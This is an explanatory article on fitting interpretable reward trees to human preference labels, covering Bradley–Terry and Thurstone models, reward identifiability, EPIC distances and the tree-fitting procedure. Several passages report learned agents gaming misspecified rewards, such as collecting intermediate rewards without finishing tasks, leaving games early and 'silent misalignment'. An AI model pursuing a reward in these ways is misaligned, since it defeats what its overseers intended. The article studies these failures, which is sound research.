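# Learning interpretable reward trees from human preferences

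## Preference labels, reward functions and decision trees

A reward tree is a decision tree that scores the behaviour of an artificial agent, such as a simulated car or aircraft, one step at a time. The agent learns to maximise its total score, so the tree defines its objective. People compare pairs of recorded runs and choose the better run in each pair, and an algorithm fits a tree that accounts for their choices. Bewley and Lecue (2022) proposed the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* as a readable alternative to the neural networks that most earlier work had used for the same purpose.

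### An agent, a goal and a reward

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to train an agent, such as a car that has to reach a marked spot in an empty yard. One of Bewley and Lecue's experiments used a very similar task, with a simulated car called RoboCar whose goal moves from run to run. The car's state at each step is its position, its heading and the goal's location. The car takes an action, such as turning the wheel, and ends up in a new state. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training consists of changing the policy. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run.

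The reward function assigns a number to every step, and the return of a trajectory is the sum of those numbers. For example, suppose two four-step drives begin at the same point. Drive A has rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 3, for a return of 5, and drive B has rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1, for a return of 3. Training shifts the policy towards drives like A. Many training algorithms also multiply later rewards by a discount factor a little below 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. The calculations below omit discounting.

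Textbook problems come with a reward function, but in practice an engineer has to write one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the ways this goes wrong, such as agents that accumulate intermediate rewards without ever finishing the task and agents that leave a game early to avoid a penalty. Some objectives are also hard to write down at all. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) deals with aircraft handling, and reports that a pilot can recognise good flying without being able to say what makes it good. Such a pilot can still judge recordings without having to write a reward function.

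### Why people compare instead of scoring

A preference label records only that an evaluator judged one trajectory of a pair better than the other, without scoring either. If evaluators scored trajectories out of ten, they would have to hold the scale in memory, where it drifts, so a trajectory that earns a 7 in the first minute may earn a 5 by the end of the hour. Bewley and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which people found relative judgements easier than absolute ones and varied less in making them.

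Kaufmann and colleagues credit comparisons with less bias and inconsistency than ratings, but point out that each one conveys little information. Bewley and Lecue estimate that a person can provide 600 to 620 labels in about an hour, and each label records only which option the person preferred. With so little information, a fitting algorithm can easily reward something that merely accompanied the good drives in the data. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

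Comparisons also work badly when the two runs start differently. If one drive started facing the goal and the other started facing away from it, the evaluator has to decide whether to judge the driving or the outcome. Some interfaces let people mark a pair as equal or incomparable. The fitting step usually treats the runs in an equal pair as equally likely to be preferred. Marking a pair as incomparable removes it from the data.

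Many experiments replace the human evaluator with an oracle, a program that computes both returns under a known reward function and labels the pair accordingly. This avoids the expense of human labels and lets researchers check a learned reward against the true one. It also favors the method somewhat, because the oracle adds up rewards step by step, as the model of human choice in the next few paragraphs assumes, and people may not.

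### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from labels to numbers, one needs an assumption about how returns produce choices. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from its original form, in which every item has a hidden positive strength *p*, and a judge picks item *i* over item *j* with probability *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). Strengths have to be positive and returns do not, so the next step is to set each strength to the exponential of the return *G* divided by a constant β. A line of algebra then gives

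$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\frac{G(A) - G(B)}{\beta}\right)}$$

where *A* ≻ *B* means that the evaluator prefers *A*. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and its only input is the difference in returns.

The returns of the two drives differ by 5 − 3 = 2. With β = 1, the probability that an evaluator prefers drive A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The temperature β sets how noisy the choices are. For the same two returns, the probability is 0.73 at β = 2 and 0.98 at β = 0.5. The probability of choosing the drive with the higher return approaches 1 as β approaches zero and 0.5 as β grows.

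*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the Bradley–Terry formula as a tractable approximation, not as a claim that human values really are single numbers or follow a logistic curve. Bewley and Lecue instead chose the cumulative normal curve from Louis Thurstone's 1927 model. Bewley and colleagues later switched to Bradley–Terry and found that it made little difference to the result.

The shape of the curve is probably a smaller problem than the assumption that people assess each step separately and then add the steps up accurately. Bewley and Lecue say in an appendix that they adopt this assumption for mathematical convenience. Psychologists have found that people overweight the end of an experience and its most intense moments. Bewley and Lecue tried to reduce that effect by showing both trajectories side by side as short looping videos with no time limit, but they had no similar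 remedy for anticipation. An evaluator may prefer drive B because the car was obviously about to arrive, and the fitting algorithm will then attribute that preference to the steps that B did contain. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) includes a theoretical analysis of how the inferred rewards depend on what one assumes about how people form preferences.

### Two ways to count errors

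Fitting a reward function means searching for one whose predictions agree with the labels, and there are two common measures of disagreement.

The negative log-likelihood penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily. It is the sum, over all labels, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the evaluator's choice. If the model gave drive A a probability of 0.88, the label adds 0.13 to the loss when the evaluator picked A and 2.13 when the evaluator picked B.

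The 0-1 loss counts the labels that the model predicts wrongly. A prediction is wrong if it gives the evaluator's actual choice a probability of 0.5 or less, so a tie counts as an error. Bewley and colleagues report the loss as a fraction of all labels, which means random guessing scores 0.5.

The negative log-likelihood and the 0-1 loss can rank reward functions in opposite orders. Suppose there are three labelled pairs of trajectories. Reward function X gives the preferred trajectory a lead of 2 in two pairs and a deficit of 0.1 in the third, while reward function Y gives it a lead of 0.1 in all three. At temperature 1, X has the lower negative log-likelihood (1.00 versus 1.93), but Y has the lower 0-1 loss (0 versus 1). The 0-1 loss is also useless for gradient descent, the method of small successive adjustments that trains neural networks, because a slight change to a reward usually leaves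 the loss unchanged.

A low value on either measure does not guarantee a good agent. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the reward function is fitted to compare trajectories accurately but is then used to train a policy.

### What no number of labels can settle

Adding 10 to every reward in the two four-step drives raises the returns to 45 and 43, but the difference is still 2 and the predicted probability is still 0.88. If all trajectories have the same length, no number of labels can determine this constant. If lengths differ, the constant affects comparisons, because a five-step drive gains 10 more than a four-step one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that comparisons between fragments of every length are enough to determine it, given unlimited data from an evaluator who follows the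 Bradley–Terry model.

The constant is also harmless in training if every run lasts equally long, but it matters a great deal if runs can end early. The agent gains by prolonging a run when all rewards are positive and by ending it when all are negative. Bewley and colleagues used this in a landing task, where the end of a run generally meant success, by forcing all rewards to be negative. They justify this on the grounds that shifting or rescaling the underlying utility does not change preferences. That is correct for the returns of whole trajectories, but for per-step rewards it holds exactly only when trajectories are equally long, and landings in their simulator end at different times.

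Rescaling the rewards by a positive factor changes the confidence of a prediction but not its direction. For example, doubling every reward changes the returns to 10 and 6 and raises the predicted probability from 0.88 to 0.98. Doubling the temperature as well brings the probability back to 0.88, so the scale of the rewards is arbitrary if the fitting procedure can also choose the temperature. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the corresponding result for reward models that learn their own noise level.

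If an evaluator errs more often on close calls, the frequency of the errors shows how close each call is, whereas an evaluator who never erred would provide only an ordering of trajectories. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons with this kind of error determine the reward function more tightly than perfect ones. However, their proof requires the evaluator to judge the same pair repeatedly, and Bewley and Lecue's sampling scheme never repeats a pair.

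Labels on whole runs also don't determine when in the run the reward arrives. For example, a progress rule might give the car 1 for every metre it gets closer to the goal, while a lump-sum rule gives nothing until the last step and then subtracts 1 for every metre still to go. A drive that starts 10 metres out and stops 2 metres short earns 8 under the progress rule and −2 under the lump-sum rule. A drive that starts at the same distance and stops 5 metres short earns 5 and −5. The gap between the drives is 3 under both rules, so comparisons of complete drives from the same starting distance cannot distinguish the rules. (Skalse and colleagues prove a general version, in which the interchangeable rules differ by what the field calls potential shaping.) However, an agent would usually learn much faster from the progress rule. Two trees that look quite different may also fit the labels equally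 well.

### A tree with three leaves

A decision tree is a nested set of yes-or-no tests. A tree for the car might use two features, which are the measured quantities that a reward function takes as input: distance to the goal in metres, and heading error, the angle in degrees between the direction the car faces and the direction of the goal. At the top, or root, is the test "distance below 2". The "yes" branch runs straight to leaf 1. The "no" branch runs to another test, "heading error below 45", whose branches end in leaf 2 and leaf 3. Each leaf holds a reward:

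- Distance below 2: reward 3 (leaf 1).
- Distance 2 or more, heading error below 45: reward 1 (leaf 2).
- Distance 2 or more, heading error 45 or more: reward 0 (leaf 3).

This tree produces the returns of 5 and 3 from earlier.

| Step | Drive A: distance, heading error | Leaf and reward | Drive B: distance, heading error | Leaf and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 m, 80° | leaf 3, 0 | 7 m, 80° | leaf 3, 0 |
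| 2 | 6 m, 30° | leaf 2, 1 | 6 m, 30° | leaf 2, 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 m, 10° | leaf 2, 1 | 4.5 m, 20° | leaf 2, 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 m, 5° | leaf 1, 3 | 3 m, 10° | leaf 2, 1 |
| Return | | 5 | | 3 |

Bewley and Lecue compute the same sum by counting the steps spent in each leaf. Drive A spends one step in leaf 1, two in leaf 2 and one in leaf 3, so its return is 1×3 + 2×1 + 1×0 = 5. Under a given tree, only these counts matter, not the order of the steps. The leaf values are meaningful only relative to each other. Values of 4, 2 and 1 would predict the same choice between these drives with the same confidence, so a reward of 0 in leaf 3 does not mean those steps are neutral.

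Each test in this tree is an axis-aligned split, meaning it compares one feature with one threshold. On a chart with distance along one axis and heading error along the other, every split is a line parallel to an axis and every leaf is a rectangle. With more features, the leaves are higher-dimensional boxes. One tree that Bewley and Lecue fitted to people's labels for RoboCar starts much like the invented one, with the highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal and a smaller one within 5.84, but its lower splits are less sensible.

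Boxes restrict what the reward can express. The reward is constant within each box, so a car facing the goal earns 1 per step at both 50 metres and 2.1 metres, and the reward gives it no incentive to move closer until it happens to cross the 2-metre line. Extra leaves make the steps finer, but a slanted boundary, such as a safe speed that falls with distance, needs a staircase of small boxes. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) grant that boxes often work when there are few features, but argue that they do not scale to inputs such as images. The features also have to be supplied by people. For the aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues consulted engineers and drew up 30 features; the fitted trees had around 20 leaves.

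### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Anyone can check the car's tree by reading three lines. This kind of readability comes from the model's form and is called intrinsic interpretability. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation after training, for example by ranking the inputs that most affected a network's score or testing how the score changes when the input changes.

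A decision tree can be the model itself or a post hoc explanation of another model. Researchers fit explanatory trees to imitate an existing neural network, and such a tree can misrepresent the network, perhaps in situations that nobody thought to test. A reward tree avoids this problem because the agent trains on the numbers in its leaves.

Intrinsic interpretability is a matter of degree, since a person can take in three rules at a glance and twenty with some patience, but hardly a thousand. It also applies only to the reward function. The agents that Bewley and colleagues trained on reward trees still used neural networks to predict how the aircraft would move, and even someone who fully understands the tree cannot tell from it how well such an agent will fly. To find out, Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights for the best reward function of each type on each task.

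## Why reward models are usually neural networks, and what their opacity costs

Researchers often call any learned reward function a reward model. Before reward trees, reward models fitted to preference labels were usually weighted sums of a few features or neural networks. A weighted sum is even easier to read than a tree, and a network can represent far more, so the case for trees depends on the drawbacks of these two alternatives.

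### Weighted sums of features

A linear reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. For the car, it might subtract 0.4 for every metre to the goal and 0.01 for every degree of heading error, so one metre matters as much as 40 degrees.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, fitted linear rewards in simulated driving and then ran a study with real people. The return of a drive is the weighted sum of its feature totals, so a correct label preferring drive A to drive B rules out every set of weights that gives B the higher return. Sadigh and colleagues generated each new pair of drives to rule out as much of the remaining space of weights as possible. Their method reached the desired reward faster than alternatives that did not choose or generate pairs this way.

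But a linear reward has no thresholds or interactions between features. In the tree with three leaves, when the car is 5 metres from the goal, correcting its heading error from 80 to 10 degrees raises the reward from 0 to 1. At 1 metre, the same correction leaves the reward at 3. A linear reward would change by the same amount at every distance, so no choice of weights can reproduce the tree.

An engineer can fix this by adding two yes-or-no features: "within 2 metres", with weight 3, and "2 metres or more away with heading error below 45", with weight 1. These reproduce the tree exactly, but the engineer has to know the thresholds in advance. A reward tree is a linear reward over features like these, and the fitting algorithm finds them.

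Thresholds are common in real objectives. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) gives the reward function of an oracle for a task in which one jet chases another. It subtracts 100 at any step below an altitude of 50, and also subtracts the amount by which the distance between the jets differs from 20. A reward linear in altitude would give each extra unit of height the same value, whether the jet was at 10 or at 1,000. A tree captures the altitude rule with one split, but can only approximate the distance rule with a series of steps.

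### Networks on raw inputs

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) learned a reward function without hand-made features. The function was a neural network, and for Atari video games its input was the last four screen images. Contractors compared pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds, taking three to five seconds per pair. The network trained on their choices while the agent trained on the network's scores. Experiments with human labels took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of the contractors' time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function to write by hand.

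Networks can also be trained directly on the preference loss. Suppose a network gives drives A and B returns of 5 and 3, and the evaluator picked B. With β = 1, the derivative of the negative log-likelihood with respect to the gap between the returns is 0.88, so the next update narrows the gap. If the evaluator had picked A, the derivative would be −0.12, and the update would widen the gap by a much smaller amount. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing such derivatives, works out the corresponding correction for every weight in the network. The thresholds in an ordinary tree can't be corrected this way, because shifting a threshold slightly usually moves no recorded step from one leaf to another, so the loss stays the same.

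Among other refinements, Christiano and colleagues assumed that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted probability for drive A from 0.88 to 0.84 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They also averaged several networks, each fitted to a different sample of the labels. The average may guide the agent better, but anyone who wants to understand the objective has to interpret several networks instead of one.

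Not all of their tasks needed a network. In the simulated robotics benchmarks, the true reward functions were simple combinations of distances, positions and velocities, so a linear reward with well-chosen features could have represented them. The Atari results are better evidence for using networks, because nobody had supplied features for the screen images.

### What opacity costs

Bewley and colleagues point out that a learned reward function is a model of what a person prefers, the objective that the agent pursues, and the causal link between the two. If nobody can read it, people lose both an explanation of what the agent does and a way to check that the agent will do what they want.

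Suppose the car turns 7 metres from the goal. Under the three-leaf tree, the turn moves the car from leaf 3 to leaf 2 and earns it 1 more per step, so we can say the car turned to bring its heading error below 45 degrees. A network might return 0.2 before the turn and 0.9 after it, but no one could identify any part of its calculation as the value of heading. Explaining the policy wouldn't supply the reason for the turn, because, as Kalra and Brown note, such explanations show what triggers an action but not why the agent learned to take it.

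Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, expect an agent's objective to remain easier to understand than its behaviour, and expect the difference to grow as agents improve. They borrow an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot predict the driver's turns but can predict that the car will arrive at the airport. If they are right, a readable objective is more useful for understanding a capable agent than a less capable one.

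The usual way to check whether a learned reward is aligned is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does, which takes a lot of computation. If the agent does badly, the fault may lie in the reward or in the training, and the reward may still be wrong even if the agent does well. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent whose learned reward ranks them A, C, B. In testing, the agent goes to A, so the error goes unnoticed. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Kalra and Brown call such a fault silent misalignment.

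In one experiment, Gleave and colleagues trained an agent to steer a point around a wall while learning its reward function from demonstrations. The agent earned an average return of −5.43 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. But a new agent trained from scratch on the same learned reward earned −27.3, a problem that the first agent's behavior would not have revealed.

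Testing the reward on held-out labels has a similar limit. The labels cover situations that earlier agents reached, and an agent that maximises the learned reward may reach different ones.

### Saliency maps and counterfactual inputs

Michaud and colleagues looked for faults by examining the reward networks themselves. They trained the networks on the true rewards of recorded steps, which is easier than learning from human labels, and still found faults.

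In one small grid world, a goal block appears in one of two corners, and the agent receives 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The reward network receives an image from before each step and one from after it. Michaud and colleagues computed a saliency map, the derivative of the reward with respect to each pixel, and found that the network was sensitive almost entirely to the second image. That made little sense under the true rule, because once the agent has covered the goal, only the first image shows where it was. They guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 0 if any goal block is visible after the step and 1 if none is.

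They then tested the guess with counterfactual inputs, images edited to show situations that might never arise. The network's reward was close to 1 when the goal block was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing. It was close to 0 when the agent was on one of two goal blocks, and negative when there were many blocks.

The shortcut did little harm in a new world with two goals. The network's rewards were numerically wrong there but still higher on a goal than off it, and an agent trained on them did about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the shortcut would be disastrous in a world with an object that removes every goal block, because the agent would learn to seek out that object.

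For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the reward changed. In Breakout, the most important region was around the ball. In Seaquest, it was the score display, which changes at the moment the player scores, whereas Breakout's display updates one step too late to be useful. Without the display, the Seaquest network's rewards became much noisier, as the blurring results had suggested. Yet an agent trained on those noisier rewards earned 540, or 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward earned without the display. With the display, the agent trained on the network's rewards earned 712, only 41% of what the true reward achieved with it. Blurring correctly identified what the network depended on, but it was a poor guide to how much that dependence affected the trained agent's performance.

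Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to generate hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them, and warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reached a similar view of saliency maps for game-playing agents, finding that researchers often drew subjective conclusions from them that no observation could refute.

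### Simplifying a reward before inspecting it

Some rewards are hard to read only because of how they spread credit over time, like the progress and lump-sum rules for the car. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, search for the simplest reward function that is equivalent to the learned one. They assign each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and replace the reward *r* with

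$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *a* is the action, *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Gradient descent then looks for potentials that bring most rewards close to zero, or that make rewards change as little as possible from one step to the next.

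This worked well on rewards that Jenner and Gleave had deliberately disguised. On a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, they added random potentials until the pattern was unrecognisable, and the search recovered something close to the original. It worked less well on reward functions learned from oracle labels. On the grid, these still looked very noisy after simplification, and the goal was only somewhat easier to see. The results were better on mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, but noise remained.

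Jenner and Gleave attribute the noise that remains in a learned reward after simplification to real errors, because their method completely removed the disguise they had added to the true mountain car reward. A person still has to work out what those errors would make an agent do. The simplified reward can also be easier or harder to train on than the original, even though the two have the same best policies.

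### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Gleave and colleagues replaced visual inspection with a single number, the EPIC distance (short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward function *R* to a standard form that removes the effect of potentials. Let *m*(*s*) be the average reward for taking a random action in state *s* and ending up in a random state, and let *M* be the average of *m* over randomly drawn states. The standard form is then

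$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma M$$

The distance between the two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their standardised versions over a chosen collection of steps. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

The point-and-wall task, where preference labels came from an oracle, shows that the choice of steps matters. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward function, Mirage, by hand to defeat the measure. Mirage matches the true reward except near a spot on the wrong side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal.

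| Reward function | Distance from true reward, steps from a random agent | Distance, steps from random and expert agents mixed | Return of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Learned from preference labels | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On steps from a random agent, Mirage seems closer to the true reward than the reward learned from preferences does, because the random agent hardly ever reaches the spot where Mirage is misleading. Yet Mirage produces the worst agent in the table. Adding an expert's steps reveals the fault, because the mixed agent often gets around the wall and then strays, but someone checking a real reward would not know which spot to visit.

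EPIC also requires a reference reward, which people usually don't have when they are learning one. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards from different methods is more likely to be right, but methods that share biased labels could also share an error. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that computing the exact standard form requires every possible transition between states, so it is feasible only in small environments and must be approximated in larger ones.

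Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small loss of performance relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. They propose a family of distances that does provide this guarantee. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation with lost performance was 0.856 for one of their distances and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task, however, their sampled estimate was about 0.9 for two equivalent rewards whose true distance is 0, though it still ranked the test rewards in the right order.

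### Explanation after the fact or a readable model

In 2019, Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions people should build models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a network everywhere would be the network itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also denied that readable models are generally less accurate when the features are meaningful. Bewley and colleagues cite her on the dangers of opaque algorithms.

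Her point about unfaithful explanations applies to the explanatory trees that imitate a network. It applies less to counterfactual inputs, which show the network's own outputs, or to simplification by potentials, which exactly preserves the ranking of policies. Even when these methods are accurate about everything they examine, they can miss the input that matters.

Newer work has extended the tools without closing that gap. Most of it concerns reward models for language models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses counterfactual checks to judge explanations, *reward-lens* (2026) adapts methods for tracing a network's internal calculations, and *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a high reward back to similar training comparisons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post hoc methods can succeed but argues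 that ordinary training doesn't ensure that they will, because it optimises only for prediction. The paper advocates building interpretability into the model instead, so it is not neutral, but its conclusion agrees with Michaud and colleagues' warning about their own methods.

The same paper raises what it calls the Rashomon problem. Many different models can fit the same data equally well, so a faithful explanation of one of them may be arbitrary. The problem applies to trees too, because more than one tree can fit the labels. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue similarly that in science a model can predict well, and an explanation can describe the model perfectly, without either revealing how the phenomenon works. Applied to rewards, this separates the roles that Bewley and colleagues describe. A tree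 shows the agent's objective exactly, but its agreement with the labels does not show whether the pilot who supplied them thinks in terms of "altitude below 50".

The main reply to Rudin is that simple models may get complicated preferences wrong. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that readable forms, including trees, can reduce performance, and therefore explains networks post hoc. Bewley and colleagues found trees broadly competitive with networks on the aircraft tasks, but the labels came from oracles whose reward functions used only features available to the trees, so no relevant feature could be missing. With human labels, people may care about something that nobody thought to measure. Skalse and colleagues cite a proof that optimising a reward that omits relevant features can, under certain assumptions, be arbitrarily bad.

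A missing feature is also harder to spot than a bad rule. An engineer who reads "altitude above 5,000: high reward" can object to it, but will notice that the tree omits passenger comfort only if they think of comfort themselves. A network trained on raw inputs can at least use anything the sensors record. However, Bewley and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that larger models are more prone to causal confusion.

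### When a tree is the better choice

A tree makes most sense when a moderate number of meaningful features covers what people care about. The 30 aircraft features are quantities such as distance, roll and thrust, so a pilot can understand a split on any of them and dispute it. A split on the brightness of one Atari pixel would be just as easy to read but meaningless. If the features combine additively, a linear reward is simpler, and a tree adds only steps.

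An interpretable reward model is worth the trouble only when the stakes are high enough. If a bad policy in a game would waste only computing time, training the agent on a neural network's reward and watching the result is a reasonable test. It is a poor test for an aircraft controller, because the test flights may never include the dangerous situations.

A tree is also useful when someone other than its builder has to approve or apply the objective. In 2023, Bewley and colleagues proposed using reward trees to score the flights of both human and artificial pilots and to give the reasons for each score. A trainee who loses marks can then see which rule applied and when, and an instructor who thinks the rule is wrong can say so.

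## Fitting a reward tree to preference labels

The procedure for fitting a reward tree's rules and rewards has four stages. It estimates a return for each whole trajectory, sets a reward for each leaf, adds splits one at a time, and then removes the splits that aren't worth keeping. Bewley and Lecue designed the original version, and Bewley and colleagues revised most of it in 2022. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, describe nearly the same revision and give more of the reasons for it. Labels often arrive while the agent is still learning, but each refit uses a fixed set of the trajectories and labels collected so far, as do the examples below.

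### Choosing the features

A tree can only test features that someone has supplied, so these must be chosen before the tree is fitted. Each step in the aircraft simulator consists of 78 numbers, of which 37 describe the two jets before the step, 4 are the pilot's controls, and 37 describe the jets afterwards. Bewley and colleagues reduced these to 30 features. They wanted enough detail to cover all three of their tasks without hinting too strongly at the answer to any. The oracle for flying in formation used only three of the features and the oracle for the chase used four, so part of the job was to find the relevant ones. The selection is visible in a tree because each split tests a single feature.

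The definition of a feature affects how many splits a rule needs. A single split on the absolute roll angle can penalise banking in either direction, but the same rule needs two splits if the angle is signed. In RoboCar, the bearing to the goal was signed, and a tree that Bewley and Lecue fitted to people's labels split it twice, at −2.15 and 2.18 radians.

Many of the 30 aircraft features measure change, such as the speed at which one jet closes on the other. A split on closing speed can reward progress at any distance, which a box defined by distance alone cannot do.

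However, some features overlap. The aircraft list includes both the distance to the other jet and the horizontal distance, which will often divide the recorded steps in almost the same way. Which of them appears in the tree may then depend on a few labels, so a reader should not infer much from the choice.

Bewley and Lecue used the raw states and actions of their simulators as features. This worked for RoboCar partly because the state already included the distance to the goal. A tree with only the car's coordinates could not have represented "within 2 metres of the goal", since the goal moves from run to run. None of the trees they fitted to people's labels split on an action. This suggests that the state alone may be enough to describe what people want, although Bewley and Lecue are wary of generalising.

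### Why the fitting has several stages

Ideally, an algorithm would choose the splits and the leaf rewards together so that the predicted preferences match the labels as closely as possible. Bewley and Lecue call this computationally intractable. Gradient descent can't adjust the split thresholds, and there are too many possible trees to try them all. With 200 flights of 20 steps, each feature takes up to 4,000 values, so 30 features offer about 120,000 possible first splits. There are more than ten billion ways to choose two successive splits, and a tree with 20 leaves has 19 splits.

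Some trees can be trained by gradient descent, but their rules combine several features at once, which makes them much harder to read. Bewley and colleagues decided against such trees in 2023 for this reason. Their procedure replaces the intractable problem with a series of easier ones. Each has a reasonable solution, but together the solutions are not guaranteed to produce the best tree.

### A return for each trajectory

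The procedure first estimates each trajectory's return from the preference labels alone, without using the features. Suppose an evaluator compares four ten-step drives in all six possible pairs and always prefers the higher-numbered drive. Drive 4 wins all three of its comparisons and drive 1 wins none. The procedure uses these results to estimate a return for each of the four drives.

Bewley and Lecue used Thurstone's model for this. It assumes that an evaluator's impression of a trajectory varies from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ, and that the evaluator prefers whichever trajectory makes the better impression at the time. This gives

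$$P(A \succ B) = F\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\sigma_{AB}}}\right)$$

where *F* is the cumulative normal curve, σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of the two impressions and σ_AB is their covariance. A simplification known as Case V sets the square root to 1 for every pair. A label then translates directly into a gap. If the evaluator prefers *A* with probability *y*, the gap between the means is *F*⁻¹(*y*), which is 1.28 when *y* is 0.9. The estimates are the values of μ that minimise

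$$\sum_{(A,B)} \left[F^{-1}(y_{AB}) - (\mu_A - \mu_B)\right]^2$$

This is an ordinary least squares problem, which can be solved in one calculation once the arbitrary constant is fixed, for example by making the estimates average zero.

A label of *y* = 1, meaning complete certainty, would imply an infinite gap, so Bewley and Lecue clipped all labels to between 0.1 and 0.9. In their experiments with people, participants rated each pair from 0 to 10, which gave some information about the strength of a preference as well as its direction. Bewley and Lecue converted these ratings to probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, with a 5 becoming 0.5. The oracles gave only labels of 0.1, 0.9 or, for equal returns, 0.5.

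When every label is 0.9, the estimates for the four drives are −0.96, −0.32, 0.32 and 0.96. They are evenly spaced, and their origin and scale are arbitrary, so we can rewrite them as 0, 4, 8 and 12.

Least squares also requires a chain of comparisons between every two trajectories. Bewley and Lecue ensured this by including an already labelled trajectory in each new comparison, so each new label could add at most one new trajectory. Their oracle experiment with a fixed set of RoboCar runs had 1,000 trajectories and 600 labels. At least 399 trajectories therefore had no label, and the procedure leaves these out when it sets the rewards.

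Clipping gives every clear win the same target gap of 1.28, whether the drives are neighbours in the ranking or at opposite ends. The estimated gap between drives 1 and 4 is 1.92, and least squares counts the excess over 1.28 as an error even though the prediction is right. Bewley and colleagues later called the clipping awkward because it biases the preference probabilities. They changed models for this reason and to be consistent with earlier work by other researchers.

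### From Thurstone to Bradley–Terry

The revised procedure estimates the returns *g* by minimising the negative log-likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$\sum_{(a,b)} \log\left(1 + e^{\,g_b - g_a}\right)$$

where *a* is the preferred trajectory in each labelled pair and *b* is the other. Mathematically this is a small change. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) treats the two models as the same kind of regression, one with a logistic curve and the other with a normal one. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), which presents statistical software for analysing comparisons, reports that in practice their estimates are nearly identical. Bewley and colleagues found little difference either.

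Bewley and Lecue, however, had tried Bradley–Terry first and rejected it. It gave most trajectories estimates very close to 0 and a few outliers estimates several orders of magnitude larger, and these outliers dominated the leaf rewards. A single mistaken label often reordered the trajectories dramatically.

The skew may have come from the algorithms they used, though this is a guess based on its fit with the observed results. Both algorithms normally output Bradley–Terry strengths, which are exponentials of returns. Returns of 0, 4, 8 and 12 correspond to strengths of 1, 55, 2,981 and 162,755, so drive 4 would dominate any average of the strengths. The later version estimates the returns themselves, which would remove this problem.

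The sensitivity to mistakes is harder to explain. If the evaluator mistakenly prefers drive 1 to drive 4, drives 3 and 4 have two wins each, and drives 1 and 2 have one each. When every pair has exactly one label of the same strength, both models rank trajectories by their number of wins, so both produce the same order, with drives 3 and 4 tied for first and drives 1 and 2 tied for last. Bewley and Lecue had labels for only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and any real difference between the models probably depends on that sparseness.

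### Labels that never contradict one another

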